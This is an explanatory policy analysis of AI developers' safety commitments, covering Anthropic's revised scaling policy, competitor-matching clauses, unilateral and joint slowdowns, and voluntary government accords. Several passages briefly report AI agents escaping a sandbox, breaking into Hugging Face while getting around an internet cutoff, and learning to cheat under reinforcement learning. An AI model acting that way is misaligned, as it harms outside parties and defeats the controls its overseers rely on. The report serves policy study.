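- Any benefits of keeping its models available or making more capable ones.
- What it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must also approve the report, which makes the argument harder to use casually. But the policy doesn't define a "major role", and it sets no level of absolute risk above which the argument is unacceptable.

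### The case for dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The developer that paused also loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence others. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

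In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also explained that in 2023 it had expected a model crossing a threshold to help persuade governments and other companies to act. But its tests could no longer show that the biological risk was low, and couldn't show that it was high either, so they were a weak argument for regulation. Meanwhile, American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to implement alone, since RAND considers its own security level 5 "currently not possible".

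Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, adds that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Staff knew that declaring a high threshold crossed could force a pause, which Karnofsky thinks would have had little public benefit, so they were under great pressure to conclude that models fell short of the threshold. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. He credits the old policy with getting the company to build strong classifiers, a difficult but achievable goal. Anthropic could not have protected its model weights from states in the time available without pausing, possibly for years.

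Karnofsky also thinks that if Anthropic paused alone now, it would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He accepts that a pause could be right in the future, but doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances well enough to promise one in advance.

Anthropic's official account describes competition in AI as a collective action problem, which developers can help solve by promising to match one another. Karnofsky doubts that the industry works this way, because he thinks some companies would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He therefore regards the commitments that depend on competitors mostly as a statement of intentions that can do little good or harm. If he is right, these promises can still help among developers that want to be careful, but they won't restrain the companies that would take advantage of a lone pause.

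### A promise withdrawn before it took effect

Critics object that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause just as it began to constrain the company. Such a promise only matters when a developer has strong reasons not to pause, and by early 2026 Anthropic was getting closer to that point. On 10 February it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out. If a model crossed that threshold, the policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it announced that ASL-3 was in force.

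The timing is less damning than it looks for this threshold, because Anthropic had already published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 and Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year. But the critics are right about the higher thresholds, and Anthropic largely concedes this. It wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and Karnofsky says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years.

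Williams and Freund were also critical at first, then became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they consider the best option. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

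However, even a promise that a company will probably break can be useful. Williams and Freund acknowledge that releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly a response from regulators. A company that reports that the risk is too high and then justifies the release won't draw the same reaction. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own policies without publishing more in return.

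They suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept on its own with little sacrifice, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. They also argue that if regulation is the only solution, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

The new policy had its first serious test on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic said in a filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and didn't think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had crossed it. Karnofsky thought that declaring a comparable threshold crossed under the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to carry out its own plans for the threshold, and Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

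This early declaration is some evidence for Karnofsky's claim that a company judges itself more honestly when the consequences are milder. But Anthropic made it in an amendment to its prospectus, a document for potential investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement. The company may have been more concerned about misleading investors than about informing the public.

### Clauses that allow weaker safeguards

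Other developers' policies also refer to competitors, but mostly as a reason to do less. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI. Williams and colleagues, also at GovAI, found that at least six of these explicitly or implicitly measured risk against competitors' models:

| Company and date of policy | How competitors' models can matter |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
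| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security if publicly available models of similar capability have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a threat wouldn't occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
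| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI attaches the most conditions. Under its April 2025 wording, it must "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done, publicly acknowledge any change to its own safeguards, and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and provide evidence that they are.

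Google DeepMind stated more generally in September 2025 that adopting certain measures would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This is reasonable when several developers have equally good models, but too pessimistic for a developer with a clear lead, as the earlier example of weight theft showed.

Under Meta's definition, a model is critical only if an attack depends on that model in particular. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither model would be critical, so the definition could excuse both companies. Williams and colleagues note that it's unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

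### Can these clauses cause a downward spiral?

Suppose two companies' safeguards both score 100 on some scale. The companies take turns, each lowering its safeguards to the level it believes the other has. If both judge correctly, nothing changes. If a third company arrives with safeguards of 60, the first two drop to 60 and stop there. Matching therefore lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone, but doesn't by itself cause a continuing decline.

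Misjudgement can cause safeguards to decline. Suppose two companies start with safeguards at a level of 100, and each matches what it believes the other has. If each underestimates the other's safeguards by 10%, the first drops to 90, the second to 81, and so on. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than its competitor slows the decline, but stops it only if OpenAI's margin over the competitor is large enough to cancel the error.

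| Rule that both companies follow | Strength after ten changes, if they judge correctly | If each underestimates the other by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Match the other company | 100 | 35 |
| Stay 5% above it | 100 | 57 |
| Stay 12% above it | 100 | 100 |

The 10% figure is invented, but errors in this direction are plausible. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and a competitor that only observes a model's behaviour may miss others. Williams and colleagues add that companies may tend to overrate their own precautions and underrate everyone else's, especially under commercial pressure.

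Criticism and liability could slow such a spiral. OpenAI would invite criticism each time it publicly acknowledged weakening a safeguard. A company that weakens a safeguard may also be liable for the resulting harm, since it can't easily claim that it didn't foresee a risk it had once guarded against. Williams and colleagues draw an analogy with a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all of them liable.

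Williams and colleagues give no example of a company that had lowered its safeguards under such a clause, so the spiral remains theoretical. But even a single drop to a competitor's level can increase the risk. Attackers may not know that the competitor's model could help them, or may find it hard to use. If a better-known company then removes its safeguards, those attackers get help they wouldn't have found elsewhere.

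### What a company would have to know

To apply a clause like OpenAI's honestly, a company has to establish that a competitor's model has passed a dangerous threshold, that the competitor lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the company's own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. None of the policies that Williams and colleagues studied explains how a company would do this.

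Companies struggle to answer the first question even about themselves. Anthropic couldn't determine whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold for biological weapons. On 2 November 2026 it added to its prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration in its own development only afterwards. It will probably notice a competitor's acceleration even later, because it has to rely on published test results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or hard to compare.

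Developers also have good reasons to hide the information that competitors would need to tell whether their own promises apply. For example, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, and a competitor with promises like Anthropic's would need that kind of evidence.

The wording of a company's clause determines what happens when evidence about competitors is missing. OpenAI has to confirm a competitor's weakness before it lowers its own safeguards, so they stay in place if it knows too little. Anthropic's stricter promises apply only when it has strong evidence. Secrecy among competitors therefore weakens Anthropic's present commitments, while it should make OpenAI's exception harder to use. Anthropic's old RSP worked more like OpenAI's policy, because it started from strict safeguards and allowed exceptions.

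An outside evaluator with access to several developers could partly solve this problem by telling each company whether the conditions of its promise are met, without revealing how the others train or protect their models. But METR avoided comparing companies in its pilot assessment, so the companies would first have to agree to be compared.

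## Slowing development alone

Anthropic's scaling policy promises a delay only when the company has a significant lead, or when every competitor with a comparable model is careful. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a voluntary delay.

In September, Amodei called for slower progress. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models could barely act or deceive and researchers had little to learn from them. Today's models show many of the failures researchers need to understand. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe, but not to halt training. He thinks limits on the pace of progress need agreement across the industry and sometimes help from governments.

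### What Anthropic announced

The main measure is a delay to pretraining, the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic postponed this stage for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

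Anthropic's delay of its next frontier model covers pretraining but not the rest of its research (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Amodei describes the other steps that came with it as experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026).

| Measure | Status on 30 November 2026 | What an outsider would need to check it |
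|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining of the next model | Under way, and longer if safety work isn't far enough along in January | The original schedule and records of computer use |
| More staff on alignment, security and safeguards | Dozens have moved, and over 100 more are to follow | Staff lists, and what these people now work on |
| Repair of over 18,000 security issues in internal systems | Finished | The list of issues and how serious each was |
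| Restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models | Anthropic now requires them | Access to the clusters |
| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Promised as a trial | Logs of what the model did in those 14 days |
| No general release of new frontier models | In force until misuse classifiers improve | Nothing, because a release would be public |

Outsiders can't see most of this. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one model and planned to spend the following weeks on its later training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic had also just become a listed company, so investors could sue over a false statement about its plans.

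METR staff working inside Anthropic could check more than anyone else not employed by the company. They could see whether a large pretraining run had started, and perhaps whether researchers were using a new model too early. But it would be harder for them to establish when pretraining would have started without the safety concerns, since companies often change such schedules for ordinary reasons.

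### How much six weeks costs

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up 46% of a lead over an American competitor, compared with 23% of a six-month lead or 12% of a twelve-month lead over a Chinese one.

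The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime, and the January run may benefit from better methods or more chips. But METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, so losing a week now means losing more progress than it used to.

The loss also depends on whether competitors keep going, and OpenAI had slowed some of its own work too. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox. OpenAI says this second pause came "at a real competitive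 cost". So developers sometimes slow down alone, but OpenAI did it in response to its own failures, which is easier to justify to investors than slowing down as a precaution.

### Fourteen days or sixty

The 14-day wait is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei regards this as a spectrum. At one end, models write code to filter data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow.

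Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the two versions of the waiting period:

- Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days after it has trained a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During that time Anthropic won't apply the model to research on making future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment can go ahead.
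- The law that Amodei proposes would start with perhaps 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

Anthropic's trial lasts a sixth to a quarter as long as its chief executive wants the law to require. Anthropic also decides itself which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety research. Safety research is hard to separate from other research, because a better way to train models to follow instructions makes them both safer and more useful.

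Neither version would slow progress by as much time as Amodei hopes to gain. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested both using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The total delay is longer than one waiting period because the wait applies to each new AI model, but it is still small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

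Häggström gets a larger figure with a simpler calculation. If six more generations of models separate us from the point of no return, and no progress happens during each 14-day wait, the gain is 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate.

The wait may improve Anthropic's own safety more than it slows the industry. For two weeks, the company's safety researchers can examine a new model, for example for signs that it has learned to sabotage research, before it has had any chance to influence its successor. One developer gets this benefit whether or not its competitors wait. It also gives up little, since its other researchers lose only the new model's advantage over the old one during those two weeks.

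### What a delay can buy, and what it can lose

A delay gives a developer time to fix its own systems. If work done in December makes Anthropic's next model a little less likely to escape control, the total risk falls, as it does with any other accident prevention. The benefit comes from the work done during the delay, so the transfer of staff may matter more than the six weeks. The delay also lets Anthropic strengthen its security before there are new weights to steal.

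Slowing down can also be a costly signal, an action that demonstrates conviction because a developer without it wouldn't accept the loss. By this standard, the announcement was a weak signal. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. One day's trading doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't see it as a serious loss. If slowing down does a developer little harm, it reveals less about Anthropic's convictions, but competitors also have less to fear from copying it.

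A pause would also persuade others more if the developer could point to something alarming. When OpenAI stopped its training, the break-in that led to the decision was public knowledge. Anthropic says nothing specific prompted its own delay, so a sceptical competitor learns only that Anthropic is cautious, which it already knew.

A developer that slows down alone mainly risks losing its position. Customers and recruits may leave, as Holden Karnofsky feared when he defended Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The developer may then also lose influence over other companies. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, though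 he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the need for influence doesn't show that Anthropic has to lead, because Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still get others to improve.

Finally, a developer that stops may lose the chance to study the strongest models. This is hardly a problem in a six-week delay, because Anthropic's researchers keep all the models they have, but it becomes serious in a pause of years. By Amodei's account, researchers could learn little about the dangers of 2026 from the models of 2023, and they may learn equally little about the dangers of 2029 from today's models.

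### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. It makes these assumptions:

- Several teams race to build a transformative AI system. Each has a capability c, which chance determines, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so caution costs speed.
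- The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' systems do no harm.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's safe victory at 1 − e. The "enmity" e is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if a competitor's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, and the leader can afford this much safety:

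s = Δ / e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the leader alone raised its level to 0.6, the runner-up could win with any level below 0.3, which would put the chance of disaster above 70%. In this model, a leader can use its lead to develop more safely, but it makes everyone less safe if it raises its safety level further than its lead allows.

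The danger rises with enmity and with how much teams know about one another's capabilities, and it usually rises with the number of teams. The table gives the chance of disaster at the highest enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 67% |
| Five | 80% | 83% |

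Knowing where they stand in the race makes teams less safe, because those that know they are close cut safety measures to stay ahead. Teams that don't know where they stand have to allow for the chance that they are far ahead and could be more careful without losing their lead.

The model is a good argument against a long pause by a developer with a short lead, but it leaves out much of what could make a lone slowdown useful. In the model, each team chooses only once, so none can respond to a competitor's restraint. It also assumes that only the winner's system can do harm, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though no one had won a race. And it ignores that some safety work, such as repairing faulty graders, also improves the product.

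### An experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people race each other in a game. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

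The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict the choice. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants from 172 pairs:

- Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Other things being equal, the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, and this held in every version of the analysis.
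- When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by 21% to 26%. Equivalently, each step behind raised them by about 27% to 34%. The effect was statistically significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113).

The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which the paper's title stresses, is thin. It comes from an unplanned analysis, and the estimated effect is slightly reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The evidence that players respond to their opponent's last move is much stronger. If companies behaved like these players, one developer's restraint would make its competitor more likely to hold back too, which the 2016 model can't capture. But companies have investors, more than one competitor and far more at stake, and they can't see each other's choices after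 every round.

### Whether one developer should stop

Nobody in this debate thinks one developer slowing down alone is the best outcome. People disagree about what a developer should do if it can't get others to slow down too.

Some argue that a developer that stops alone does no good or even does harm. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, Decker (2026) argues that careful developers need a lead and some market power to afford expensive precautions, and that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and take more risks. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes developers genuinely want to slow down but warns that one that does so alone may hand control of the technology to whoever doesn't. In June, Fortune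 (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the fullest version of this case in *Against SURA*, a post about the demand to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to the summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of the hope lies in careful companies being in front when it matters. That hope shrinks if those companies stop or their most worried employees resign. In a later reply,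 quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander stresses that his second choice is for the most careful companies to agree on a pause among themselves.

Others think a developer owes it to the world to stop, whatever its competitors do. Häggström holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid doing so. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects to the alternative, in which careful companies build a lead and use it for safety at the last moment. He wants a rule that would still make the world better if everyone followed it. The rule that whoever feels responsible should accelerate fails this test, because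 every competitor can feel responsible.

A third group hopes that one developer's pause could start a joint one. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a developer stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if others don't follow. A company can define such a pause to suit its own teams and refine the definition with others later. Irving doubts that it's easier to get companies to promise to pause only if others do, because they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors.

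A rough calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let the risk of catastrophe be C if the developer continues, A if it stops and nobody follows, and J after a joint slowdown. Stopping lowers the risk if the chance that others follow is greater than:

(A − C) / (A − J)

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an illustrative risk of 20% if Anthropic moves fast and 40% if a competitor does so instead. The other numbers in the table are also hypothetical.

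| Assumption | Continue | Stop, nobody follows | Joint slowdown | Chance of others following that justifies stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is much safer than its competitors | 20% | 40% | 5% | Over 57% |
| The developer is barely safer than they are | 60% | 65% | 5% | Over 8% |
| The developer is much safer, but resumes if nobody follows | 20% | 22% | 5% | Over 12% |

Alexander's conclusion fits the first set of assumptions. People who expect fast development to end badly under any company are closer to the second, and for them even a small chance of starting a joint slowdown is enough to justify slowing down alone. Irving's proposal reduces the harm from failure, so it can appeal both to people who trust the leading developer and to those who don't. The calculation doesn't settle the moral question, because someone like Häggström may reject a gamble with everyone's lives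 at any odds.

Like Irving's pause, Anthropic's six-week delay harms the developer little if nobody follows. But Anthropic made any extension depend on its own progress on safety, not on whether competitors matched the delay.

### Slowing down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, even if the other slows down. But if each developer would rather slow down as long as the others did, the problem is trust, and one developer could help solve it by visibly slowing down.

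OpenAI's public statements fit this more hopeful description. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. They want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

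To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability were one in five, its perplexity would be 5, so lower is better. OpenAI published its own perplexity scores, which Pachocki argues are harder to manipulate than ordinary benchmarks.

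Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, welcomed the idea with reservations. According to Newsroom America, he replied that perplexity doesn't track a model's full range of capabilities well, that companies can manipulate it too, and that limiting it could push them to put more effort into training after pretraining. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures at once, though it also shared its perplexity scores. Kaplan's last objection is the most serious, because a limit on perplexity alone could encourage more reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and seems to have taught OpenAI's agents to cheat.

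Sharing scores also carries a risk if no agreement follows, because in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take less care when they know how close their competitors are. But developers would find it hard to agree on a limit without a way to measure who has reached it.

Competition law makes an agreement even harder. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

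American antitrust law mainly covers agreements between competitors, so a company faces less legal risk if it decides by itself to delay training its next model. Announcing that it will extend the delay if a named competitor does the same may be riskier, since a court could see this as an invitation to collude. Conditional pauses like this are the most likely to spread, but they could carry more legal risk than unconditional ones.

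## Whether other companies follow: voluntary commitments since 2023

One developer's precaution can also lower the total risk indirectly, if competitors copy it. In the accident example, each of the five developers has a 5% risk that a certain precaution would remove. If each of the other four has a 20% chance of adopting it anyway, the first developer's adoption lowers the total risk from 19.3% to 15.1%. If its example also raises the others' chance of adopting it to 40%, the total falls to 11.5%, which nearly doubles the reduction.

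Companies don't only learn from each other, though. Since 2023 governments have repeatedly asked them to make the same promises together.

### Four sets of promises

| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU code of practice, July 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first, later 20 | More than 20 | 6 |
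| Main promises | Eight, including testing, protecting weights and sharing information | Publish a safety framework, and hold back models whose risks can't be reduced enough | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure models, report serious incidents | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | Legal duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
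| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | The European Commission | Auditors hired by the companies |
| Penalty | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Result | Average score of 53% after 17 months | 12 companies had published a framework by March 2025 | Fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached | Too early to tell |

The wording of the 2023 commitments left large gaps. The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model already released. Under a literal reading, a company whose models stayed just behind the best had promised nothing about them. In September, when eight more companies signed, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

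The Seoul commitments went further. The UK government, which secured them with South Korea, says the companies agreed that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy models whose risks they can't sufficiently reduce. The signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates.

Companies choose whether to sign the EU code, as they do with the other three, but the duties it covers are legally binding. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the code, while companies that refuse to sign have to demonstrate it some other way. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion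 for violating it.

### How companies kept the 2023 promises

The most detailed study of any of these regimes is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses in its AI systems. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies, agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

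The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple did worst with 13%. The scores also varied greatly by subject:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
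| Testing by attackers inside and outside the company | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The top score is high partly because companies that don't make images or sound got the points automatically. The eight that do make them still averaged 84%.

The figure for weight security is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues give 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The two figures differ because the detailed scores give Palantir, a data analysis company, full marks, while the text lists it among the companies with none. Either result is poor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three requirements, Amazon and Google met one, and Meta met none.

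A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies never promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment to public reporting, and describing defences in detail may help thieves. But for each of the three security requirements, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so others could probably have said more without much danger. Some signatories also barely develop their own models and had few weights to protect.

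It's harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may help, or careful companies with large budgets may be more likely to join. A fair test would compare what the companies did with what they would have done without signing, and the study has no such comparison.

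Every company met the requirement to report what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the requirement to share non-public information with governments. This suggests that companies mostly kept the commitments that already served their interests.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because the signatories had to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated in December, still lists twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and Magic and Nvidia were among the four that joined later.

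According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. So about 60% of the signatories did what they had promised, and the rest suffered no penalty.

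The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded in the month of the deadline that companies had fallen short of their Seoul promises. The promise to hold back models whose risks can't be reduced enough is far more demanding than the promise to publish a framework. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's present policy, which lets the company release a risky model partly because competitors' models are risky too.

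### The accord of September 2026

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding.

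Competitors can write such an agreement quickly. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg got the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before, and circulated a draft before the companies' lunch with Trump. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

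The original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some when they met the government's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for these controls.
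- Also by 31 January, it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor is any good. There is also no deadline for finishing the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who counts as independent. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expects to do well. Desai's own firm sells accredited audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both options open.

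The accord may also contain little that is new. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the recommended practices. OpenAI, for instance, already had a mechanism meant to cut its agents off from the internet, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around it.

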